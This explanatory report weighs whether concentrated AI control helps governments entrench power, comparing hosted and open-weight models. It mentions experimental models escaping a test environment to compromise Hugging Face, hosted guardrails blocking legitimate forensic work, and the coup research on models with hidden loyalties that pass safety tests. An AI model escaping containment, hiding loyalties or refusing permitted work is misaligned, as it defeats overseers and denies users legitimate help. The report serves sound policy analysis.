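# Does Concentrated Control of AI Help Those in Power Stay in Power?

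## Who controls an AI system, and what entrenchment means

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers that a handful of mostly American companies own or rent. Governments buy from these companies, regulate them and at times threaten them. People in AI policy disagree about whether this arrangement makes it easier for those already in government to stay in power. Some think the remedy is to publish the models so that anyone can run a copy. Others think this would remove one of the few checks on abuse, a company's ability to refuse a request.

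A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and runs them through a long series of calculations with the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can therefore run the model and alter it. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and other people use it to remove those refusals.

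A hosted model, or closed model, stays on the servers of the company that runs it, called its provider. People use it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but its training data and code often stay private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

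### One request, followed to a server and at home

A woman who suspects that her mayor steered a road contract to a relative might ask a chatbot to help her write a complaint to the auditor. If the chatbot uses a hosted model, her phone encrypts the request before sending it, so her internet company can see which service she is contacting but not what she writes. The provider's server decrypts the message, because in an ordinary set-up the model can only process text that the server can read. Software then usually adds the provider's standing instructions, and a separate filter may check the request against the usage policy, the provider's rules on what people may do with the model. The reply comes back the same way. The provider may keep a record of the exchange with her email address and perhaps her payment details.

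So the provider can read her request, log it, refuse it, or close her account. It can also withdraw the model from her whole country. None of this takes malice. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), the safety guardrails of the leading hosted models treated the forensic work as hacking and blocked it. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. (The article's author works for Reflection, a company with a stake in open weights.)

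Now suppose that she has downloaded an open-weight model. She types the same request into a program on her laptop, which runs the model without sending her words anywhere, so no company has a record to hand over. The model may still refuse, since the developer's fine-tuning came with the download, but *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that users can often remove such guardrails easily. The developer also has no "kill switch", because it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. She still faces some risk of exposure, since the police can seize the laptop, spyware can read the screen, and the download may have left a trace.

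Much use of open-weight models does not happen on the user's own computer, because the best ones are too large for a laptop. Mozilla found that the best model a single server can support scores ten points below the highest score on a general capability index, and the best a single graphics processor can support scores twenty-three points below. People who want the stronger open models therefore tend to rent. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of the traffic on a service that passes developers' requests to many models, counts 131 companies that run models for others. If the woman uses one of them, that company can read and log her complaint just as a hosted provider could. It has less power to refuse her or cut her off, since a competitor may well be serving the same weights.

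### The layers where control can sit

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and says that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In the woman's case, the provider decides what the model will answer, but other companies decide whether the provider's servers run, and a government may have power over any of these companies. A layer becomes a chokepoint when most use must pass through it, so that whoever controls it controls the rest.

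Chips are the bottom layer. Nvidia designs most of the specialised processors that large models need, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the advanced ones for both Nvidia and its rivals. Control is most concentrated at this layer, and also least precise. A government that restricts chip sales can slow a whole country's AI industry, but it cannot single out one user or one question.

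The next layer is the cloud, the data centres that companies rent to train and run models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers outside China. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, which puts most of this layer within reach of US courts and officials.

The weights are the layer above the cloud, and the layer with the most figures available. The next layer is the app. Individuals mostly use a model through an app made by its provider, and Apple and Google decide which apps their phone stores carry. Companies increasingly build on agent platforms, which let a model carry out long tasks with software tools. Of 162 firms that named a main agent platform in an August survey, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Open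 weights have one more layer, the distribution site, and Hugging Face is the main one. If it removed a model, new users would have to look elsewhere, but every existing copy would keep working.

### Where the 88% comes from

Writers on AI policy often state that three companies account for about 88% of the AI that US businesses use through APIs. The World Economic Forum article repeats this figure, which comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo's report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), drew on a November 2025 survey that asked 495 US decision-makers what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each business, compared the results with published financial figures, and arrived at 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. The 88% figure is therefore an estimate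 of spending based on buyers' own reports, and it covers only US businesses. The report discloses that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

A newer edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), published in November 2026, puts Anthropic's share of business spending on APIs at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%, a total of 95% for the same three companies. Morning Consult polled nearly 400 US decision-makers for it in September, according to a Chinese news report, 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*.

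By use instead of spending, the trend probably runs the other way. Over the same year, open models rose from 11% to 19% of the text that US businesses processed, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Price explains the difference, since a million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost about $0.13 on an open model and about $0.70 on a closed one. If open models handle 19% of the volume, the three big providers can handle at most 81%. Volume is the better measure of who can read or refuse requests.

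Other counts differ on who leads. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, puts OpenAI first with about 56% of business spending. On OpenRouter, open-weight models took 78% of tokens in the week of November 23, 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, though closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for switching between models, so its figures can't be taken to represent the whole market. None of these figures covers consumer chatbot apps, which matter most if the concern is a government reading its citizens' conversations.

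The market for open models is also concentrated, mainly among Chinese developers. Chinese models account for 89% of US businesses' spending on open models, and one family, Moonshot's Kimi, accounts for 61%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American family, has 7%. A year earlier, Tully and colleagues found that Chinese models made up roughly a tenth of businesses' open-model use. Chinese developers and their government cannot withdraw a model that a US firm has already copied, but they control whether the next version is released and what it is trained to say.

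### The capability gap

How much capability a user gives up by choosing open weights depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, a gap usually measured in months. The latest general estimate from a research body is four months, from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model, found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than it on an index of many benchmarks, and averaged the delays. The gap grows to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the one it is catching up to. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

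Epoch warns that these numbers may be too low. Closed labs do not always release their strongest models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers could not have practised on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking skills at four to seven months.

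*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a December 3 count by an individual researcher, found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The count uses the score a model gets on public release, so it also misses models that labs keep to themselves.

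Models that fit on a home computer lag further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from August 2025, reports that they match a given day's frontier models within a year or less. A model a year behind is good enough for writing a letter to an auditor. It is more of a disadvantage against an opponent who has the newest one, such as when a newspaper is trying to protect its systems from a state's hackers.

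### Incumbents and entrenchment

In this report, an incumbent is the person, party or government that holds political power, not an established company as in business writing. Entrenchment means it becomes less likely that an incumbent can be criticised, constrained or removed.

Entrenchment depends on whether a government can be checked and removed. A government that wins a third election because voters like it has not entrenched itself, as long as the press could attack it, the courts could overrule it and the voters could have thrown it out. It has entrenched itself if it wins because the opposition's messages never reached anybody. Entrenchment comes in degrees, and a democracy's government can become partly entrenched through changes that nobody would call a coup. At the far end, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a stable totalitarian regime that no one can remove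 as an existential risk, alongside human extinction.

A government can get what it wants from a company by passing a law, obtaining a court order or signing a contract. It can also pressure the company informally, without legal compulsion, which American lawyers call jawboning. A nominally independent company is captured when payment, favours or threats lead it to serve a government's political interest. Governments use these methods for different ends, four of which need separate treatment because a provider that is essential to one may be irrelevant to another.

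The first thing control can allow is reading users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and politics, and a hosted provider may hold all of this in readable form under their names. A government that wants to know who is complaining about the mayor needs the provider's records or a live feed. If someone runs the model at home, no provider has these records, and officials have to get access to that person's laptop.

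Analysing bulk data is different because the government already has the information, such as camera footage, phone records and millions of public posts. It lacks enough people to go through it all, and a model can do that work. If the government uses a hosted model, the provider can turn it away as a customer or forbid the job in its usage policy. Downloadable weights protect dissidents from providers, but officials can download them just as easily and run the model without a provider.

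A third aim is to shape what the model says. A provider can do this through training data, fine-tuning, standing instructions or filters, and any of these can change the answers that millions of people get at once. A user who asks about the road contract and receives a bland reply cannot easily tell that a fuller one existed. Censorship by proxy is a private company's suppression of speech in line with a government's wishes or laws. Open weights offer only partial protection, because a downloaded model keeps whatever its developer trained into it unless someone has the skill to notice it and fine-tune it away.

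Last, a government may want to deny access to one journalist, to a region during protests, or to everyone except its own ministries. With a hosted model, closing an account can be enough. Once people have copied the weights, the government has to work through the other layers, by blocking download sites, restricting chips or punishing possession. Each of these is slower, more visible and harder to aim at one person.

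## The view that concentration serves incumbents and open weights are the remedy

A provider's powers to read, shape and cut off are powers that a government might like to borrow. Many supporters of open weights think governments will borrow them, and that only copies outside anyone's control can prevent it. Few of them spell out the whole argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Most people who want the most capable models have to go through one of a few companies.
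2. Each of those companies answers to at least one government.
3. Officials who can move a company can get its records of what people ask.
4. They can also have it change its model's answers for everyone at once, or close a critic's account.
5. People in government can move the companies and their opponents cannot, so the arrangement helps incumbents stay in power.
6. A copy on the user's own machine is outside any company's control, so the remedy is to publish the weights.

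Someone can accept this diagnosis and still doubt the cure, and supporters differ over how much of it they assert.

### Howard on safety rules that concentrate power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the strongest models. He starts from the technical point that a language model is a general-purpose tool. Its developer can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, just as a computer maker can't guarantee that nobody will use a laptop to send a blackmail threat. The only way to rule out misuse, he argues, is to keep the model on a server and offer the public a narrow service.

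But the people inside the company still have the whole model. They can fine-tune it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Anyone who wants power has a strong reason to get full access too. Howard expects some to train their own models (for about $100 million at 2023 prices), some to steal or bribe, and others to seek jobs at the companies or in the government departments that decide who gets access. Howard thinks a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world.

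Howard worries at least as much about companies as about governments, warning that the groups with full access could outgrow any state and would know far more than the officials trying to regulate them. That is a different danger from entrenchment. It becomes an argument about incumbents only if governments can command the companies, and Howard says less about whether they can. Howard does say that whoever controls a model through which everyone gets information can shape beliefs and censor at will. Howard also borrows a list of risks from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which includes a handful of developers setting the limits of acceptable speech.

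Howard concedes that if AI stops improving, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and give established companies some undue influence over their regulators. The argument about concentration matters only if AI becomes extremely powerful. Howard nonetheless advised against rushing, partly because of a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. AI has since advanced much faster than that forecast implied. This weakens the case for waiting but makes the warning about concentration more pressing, because full access to a model is worth more when the model is stronger.

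Howard calls open release "not a silver bullet" and also wants governments to regulate the use of models, make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure obvious weak points such as machines that print DNA.

### The dissident and the hosted chatbot

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time (Gladstein 2026, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*). If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the provider can read her plan, and a government can then request it or a spy or disloyal employee can steal it. Gladstein adds that large AI companies comply with government requests to stay in business in some countries, and points to the transparency reports in which they count such requests.

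Providers of hosted models also tend to require a credit card from a bank they trust, which shuts out billions of people, especially under authoritarian governments. A closed payment system can therefore have the same effect as a ban, even if no one orders one.

Much of Gladstein's evidence is first-hand. Over the past year the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. Gladstein describes software that activists made by talking to these assistants, such as apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. This is good evidence that AI is useful to people who oppose governments, but weaker evidence that they need open weights, since Gladstein admits that local AI is at an early stage and that the models that fit on a phone are too weak for such assistants.

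The three countries in the example also differ in how much power their governments have over an American provider, which the essay doesn't discuss. Tehran has little power over a San Francisco company that does no business in Iran, while India is a huge market with courts and regulators that an American provider can't ignore. The danger from a provider's records depends on whether the user's own government can get them from the provider, so for some dissidents a foreign company may be safer than a domestic one. I expect the argument to be strongest in the provider's home country, where people have most reason to think it doesn't apply to them.

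### Who the off-switch works on

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, disputes the main argument for keeping models closed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a dangerous path, because once the weights are public nobody can monitor abuse or revoke access. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, replies that revocation is a contract term, so it applies only to a lab's own customers. The attackers Amodei has in mind were never customers, and several leading open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are outside the US government's reach.

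Krikorian makes this point about safety, but it also applies to entrenchment. If the switch works only on people who signed up under their own names, it works much better on journalists, campaigners and opposition parties than on criminals.

Krikorian also doubts that open weights are enough. The software around a model, often called a harness, determines what the model can access, remember and do. Krikorian thinks that power is moving into this software and that the big labs are locking it up. A campaign group might run an open model and still depend on one company for the software that holds its contacts and correspondence. So Krikorian urges developers to use open harnesses, keep their stored data portable and have a second model ready.

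### The July 2026 letter

Mozilla was among the first to sign Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. The signatories ask US policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and want targeted laws against unlawful copying instead of broad limits on the technique.

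They concede that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail or be broken into in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They add that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

虎嗅网's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary, finds a weak point in an open letter's comparison of open-weight models with open-source software. Programmers can read source code line by line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. The letter's argument is therefore that people can test open models, which is a smaller advantage than transparency. The commentary also notes that the letter never mentions China, even though Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had accused Chinese developers of stealing from American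 closed models and raised the prospect of sanctions three days before it appeared.

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Palantir, but not OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Anthropic. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, attributed the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic to their plans to go public, since cheap open models threaten the prices they can charge. But OpenAI signed about a day later and was among the 32 signatories listed in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Google had joined by July 26, when IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) relayed the suggestion that Amazon had not signed because it was Anthropic's largest investor, but Amazon later signed too. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2.

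Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after it appeared, the company published its own position. In it, Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on open weights but warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments having stronger models than America's. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, observes that the company had made the same argument as the letter in June, when Washington pulled its model Claude Fable 5.

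So Gladstein's complaint that the top American AI companies oppose open weights is too broad, at least as a description of their public positions. But the letter doesn't commit its signatories to publish anything, so OpenAI and Google can support open weights in principle while keeping their best models closed.

### The commercial interest and the democratic argument

Most signatories stand to gain from what they ask for. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and 吕 reports that it plans to spend $26 billion over five years developing open-weight models, partly to make its hardware the industry standard. Microsoft rents out servers that other companies use to run open models. Meta's free models undercut rivals who charge for theirs. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that could not afford to train a large model. Both firms signed in their own names and through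 a lobby group they founded.

The argument may still be right, and people who don't sell chips have made it too. A 2024 essay published by Chatham House, a London policy institute, called concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI and said that decentralisation should be a policy goal in itself, like antitrust. It recommended public investment in models and computing power alongside open release. Giandana Gigena (2026), in *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital-rights group Access Now, argues that openness gives people more agency over AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a magazine report.

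The two arguments have different goals. The letter is about customers who want lower prices, control of their own data and freedom to change supplier, and it does not discuss censorship or surveillance. A thriving market in which thousands of firms rent open models from a few cloud companies would satisfy most of its signatories, but it would leave the dissident's questions on somebody else's server. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, also benefits from models that it can run without another company's usage policy.

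Supporters of open weights also depend on a concentrated industry. By Gladstein's account, their most vocal advocate is Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and industry insiders feared for the movement when he briefly resigned. Under Huang, Nvidia also acquired Hugging Face, so a government that wants to restrict open models can now pressure one company over both chips and downloads.

### Coups with loyal machines

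The most alarming version of the worry about concentration comes from researchers whose main remedy is not open release. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought ask how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Seizing power today requires the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who can refuse orders and officials who can leak or resign. The researchers think AI could remove that obstacle in three ways.

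Concentrated control of AI could help a few people gain or keep power in three ways. First, a head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the leader, and then no longer need anybody's consent. Second, somebody inside an AI company could secretly train models to serve that person. Such models might pass every safety test, go into military use and act on this hidden loyalty only when an opportunity arose. Third, a few executives or officials could have much better AI help than anyone else with hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, and could use it to build up power before others caught up.

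Their proposals mostly concern institutions. They say AI companies should enforce rules against helping with a coup, let auditors search for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They want governments to limit their own use of AI, oversee the companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Open weights would help with some of these dangers more than others. They do nothing about an army of machines that obeys one leader, because having a copy of a model gives a citizen no control over the army's machines. They might help with hidden loyalties, since outsiders could test the model as much as they liked, but testing might miss a loyalty that the developer planted before publishing. Open release addresses exclusive access most directly, but only if developers publish their strongest models promptly. Given the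 capability gap, a small group could still have a long head start.

### What has to be true

The view requires, among other things, that officials can in practice get AI companies to do what they want, often enough and quietly enough to matter. If companies usually refuse and aren't punished for it, a few strong providers could help prevent incumbents from entrenching themselves.

This view also requires that the number of companies make a difference. Economists who model media capture have reasons to think that many outlets are harder to silence than one, but a government that can frighten three AI companies with one regulation might frighten thirty with the same regulation.

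For concentration to help incumbents, the provider must also give the government something it lacks. Police who already tap phones and read social media may gain little from chatbot records. They can also use an open model to analyse the data they have, so publishing weights could help the incumbent as much as the opposition.

Open weights are a remedy only if several other conditions hold. People who oppose a government must be able to get the weights, run them on hardware they can afford, and do useful work with them while officials try to stop them. Enough of them must do so, because a safe option that only a few experts use does little for everyone else. The harm that criminals and terrorists do with the same weights must also be smaller than the political benefit, and officials must not be able to use that harm as an excuse for tighter control.

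## The view that providers who can refuse are a check on abuse

People who want the most capable models to stay hosted base their case on the fact that a provider that can close a journalist's account can also close a police force's. A provider sees what its customers ask for, so it can notice that a customer is compiling lists of people who criticise a minister, or writing letters from thousands of voters who don't exist. It can then refuse the work, tighten the filters for everybody the same day, or end the contract. If it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these abilities.

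### The 2023 case for controlled access

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues were the first to make this case in full, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. They accepted that open release had done far more good than harm until then, but expected developers to soon build some models too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

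Their main reason was that users can remove a model's safeguards once it is published. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came with a safety filter that users could remove by deleting one line of code. A provider can inspect the examples a customer uses to fine-tune a hosted model, but not those people use to fine-tune a published model at home. Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards on others. Researchers used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. A provider's ability to refuse harmful requests therefore depends partly on what its competitors publish.

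Fixes to a model don't reach everyone either. People install software patches because patches protect them, but a safety update to a model usually removes a capability, so the people it is meant to restrict have a strong reason to keep the old version. The paper tentatively concludes, drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, that publishing highly capable models helps attackers more than defenders, whereas the reverse is usually true of ordinary software.

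Seger and colleagues proposed two main alternatives. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and watches how people misuse the model before deciding whether to go further. Under structured access, the developer controls how people access the model, which might be through an ordinary API with filters, a special API that lets researchers study the model's internals, or a download for vetted recipients with a hidden fingerprint in each copy. They recognised that labs might favour researchers who suited their commercial interests, and suggested that an independent body decide who gets access.

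Seger and colleagues also took the worry about concentrated power seriously. They distinguished four things people may mean by democratising AI, namely sharing its development, its use, its profits or the decisions about it. Open release does most for development and least for decisions. Even its effect on development is limited, because few can afford to train a leading model, and the company that published the weights can fold volunteers' improvements back into its own products. To spread decision-making, they suggested citizens' assemblies, regulation, and a "golden share" that could outvote all other shares, held by a trust run by a representative sample of the public. This share would give the public a say in whom the company refuses.

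### What has changed since

Seger's position has since softened. In Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, a podcast interview from mid-2024, Seger called open release a net benefit in the vast majority of cases. Seger also thought people overstated the problem that weights can't be recalled, since most people will struggle to find a model once Hugging Face and GitHub remove it. This is a fair correction for casual harassment or fake nude pictures. It matters much less for political abuse, because a determined user like a security service would still have a copy.

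Seger also warned against relying only on release decisions, because models leak. In 2023, Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and the weights were public within about a week. Seger suggested that controlling the machines that synthesise DNA might be an easier way to prevent biological attacks.

The 2023 paper raised the point that a developer can publish some parts of a system and withhold others. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) take this further in the *Wisconsin Law Review*. They argue that openness is not all or nothing, that it is neither good nor bad in itself, and that the law should deal with each component separately.

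Seger and colleagues wrote mainly about whether a developer should hold a model back, and in 2023 that decision could keep a capability out of circulation for a long time. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are now about four months behind the frontier, so one company holding back a model would delay the spread of its capabilities by only months.

### Why autocrats might gain more from a free model

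The 2023 paper is mostly about criminals, terrorists and accidents. To argue that gatekeeping limits incumbents, its supporters also have to show that governments are among the users providers should refuse.

Amodei supplies much of that in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. Like the Forethought researchers who wrote about coups, he expects AI to free rulers from needing people who might refuse orders. He fears armed drones that follow every citizen, propaganda from an AI companion that has known its user for years, and AI that advises rulers on strategy. He also fears surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so outright.

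Amodei ranks the possible abusers of AI. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, then democracies that lead in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. The countries in the third group can't build a leading model, but they have the computers to run one. He worries that such a government might seize the data centres that foreign companies have built on its soil. If a model's weights are free to download, the government could run that model there without having to seize it too.

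This step turns an argument about safety into one about political power. Seger and colleagues had already listed surveillance and population control among the misuses of AI, and noted that governments from closed autocracies to advanced democracies were adopting the technology. Suppose an interior ministry and the woman with the complaint about her mayor download the same model on the same day. The ministry can feed it phone records, camera footage and tax files, run thousands of copies at once, and send officers to the addresses it picks out, while the woman has only her laptop and her letter. Free weights also spare the ministry the cost of training a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train its largest Llama 2 model, which anyone could then run on rented hardware for about $4 an hour.

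Withholding weights doesn't remove this asymmetry. The ministry would still have its files and officers, and the woman would lose the model. Amodei warns in his essay that rival powers could hold each other in check while each represses its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. A supporter of open weights would see this as a reason to let those people have it.

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes as a remedy that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have a legal right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use against them. A defendant in a country with working courts could rely on this right, but it would do little for people living under the governments at the top of his list.

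### Anthropic's position on open weights

By July 2026 the question had become a practical one. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier, and US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed labs stand to benefit when their open rivals face more scrutiny.

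On July 27, Anthropic responded to the open letter defending open weights with a statement by Amodei that was milder than the company's reputation on the issue. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because users pay only for the computing. Dangerous ones, he wrote, may carry more risk than closed models because developers can do little to guard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. He still opposed banning US businesses from using Chinese models, because terrorists and hackers seldom operate as legitimate US businesses and a ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

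He asked instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The tests would show whether open models are more dangerous. He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and said biology was the most likely exception. An attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign takes years.

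Amodei disagrees with the argument about free models when it comes to autocracy. He calls it "irrelevant" whether an authoritarian state's models have open weights, because the worst case may be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. He proposes denying China advanced chips and stopping its companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. This view is sensible for China, which can train its own models, but it leaves out the many governments that can't. For them, downloading a model may be the only way to get a strong one without asking a company.

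American companies don't deny those governments much by refusing them, however, as long as Chinese developers publish models nearly as good. A ministry that Anthropic turns away can use Kimi. Providers' refusals matter most for the few months it takes open models to catch up, unless developers everywhere hold back their strongest models. Amodei accepts holding models back for testing, but says this would have to be done globally, including in China.

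Like every company in the dispute, Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, is sceptical of the high-minded language on all sides. Anthropic sells hosted access, so opposing a ban on free competitors goes against its commercial interest. Mandatory testing suits it better, because a hosted provider would have to show that its filters work, while a developer of open weights might have to show that its model stays safe after others have fine-tuned it.

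### Buying the check, or breaking it

A provider's refusal is a decision by its managers, and a government can punish managers or pay them in ways that don't look like bribes. Amodei wants AI companies to equip democracies against autocracies, and Anthropic has done so. The Decoder reports that Claude runs on classified networks through Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to find migrants. It argues that this doesn't fundamentally conflict with Amodei's stated limits, which rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, but that his products could still help strengthen autocracy in the United States.

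The government has already punished a provider for refusing. According to Sylvain (2026), in *I’ve been studying Big Tech for a long time*, it cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract when the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the June essay, Amodei himself also proposes a new government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. He would limit the power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three) and add protections against political favouritism. If those protections failed, an incumbent could use the power to threaten the companies whose refusals are supposed to restrain incumbents.

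Defenders of gatekeeping reply that a provider's willingness to refuse doesn't depend on its conscience alone. Customers can leave a provider that serves the state too eagerly, employees can protest or resign, and courts can protect a provider that refuses.

Competition is the weakest of these. Customers can punish a provider only for what they find out about, and the government can also switch providers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight other AI companies for "lawful operational use", according to a Just Security article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of work the company objected to, but it did not leave the Pentagon without AI.

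Courts offer more protection. The Verge reported that Anthropic had sued the government, alleging that it had violated the company's First and Fifth Amendment rights. Few individual users could afford such a suit. But courts can only protect a company that wants to refuse, not make a willing one turn down work that the law allows, and the law may allow a lot. Amodei gives the example that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaching the Constitution. In the past, nobody could have listened to all of it, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out most citizens' loyalties. The case for gatekeeping is strongest here, because until legislators close such gaps, a provider's refusal may be one of the few obstacles left.

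The evidence about staff as a check is mixed. In July 2026, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter showed that employees can organise across rival firms, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it, so it is weak evidence of whether staff would defy their bosses over a surveillance contract. Willison also notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own AI tool. If rulers become more dangerous when they no longer need willing people, companies that depend less on their staff do too.

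Amodei concedes much of this. He doubts that anyone can safely entrust AI entirely to governments or to companies. He offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one safeguard, but says the industry needs stronger ones.

Another objection would stand even if providers never gave way. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argues that elected legislators should set the limits on military AI, but a ministry and a supplier are bargaining over them instead. Amodei has said he would support new civil liberties laws against AI-powered abuses, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

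## The view that institutions matter more than who holds the weights

Some people doubt that publishing a model's weights is the decision that counts most, though supporters of open weights and supporters of gatekeeping both treat it that way. The doubters have two independent reasons. Some think power over AI comes from owning the chips, data centres and software that every model needs. Others think it depends on law, and that independent courts and a free press can make a concentrated technology tolerable.

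### What an open model still depends on

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West examined what an AI system needs (models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power) and concluded that openness alone does not reduce concentration in the industry. Nobel and colleagues, the legal scholars who want the law to treat each component separately, draw on that paper and describe the dependencies in detail.

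Besides Nvidia and TSMC, the AI industry relies on ASML, the Dutch company that supplies the lithography machines for printing advanced circuits. In practice, developers who use Nvidia's chips have to work with CUDA, Nvidia's programming interface, and systems designed for CUDA are hard to move to another company's chips. Electricity is also scarce, and in some regions a large data centre waits five to seven years for a grid connection unless its owner can afford a private deal with a utility or its own power plant.

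A startup can download an open model and fine-tune it, but to serve many customers it usually has to rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, at their prices and on their terms. Common standards might make it easier to leave a provider. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, for example, gives developers one way to connect any model to data and other software. Nobel and colleagues warn that dominant firms have promoted such standards before, then returned to closed interfaces once their position was secure.

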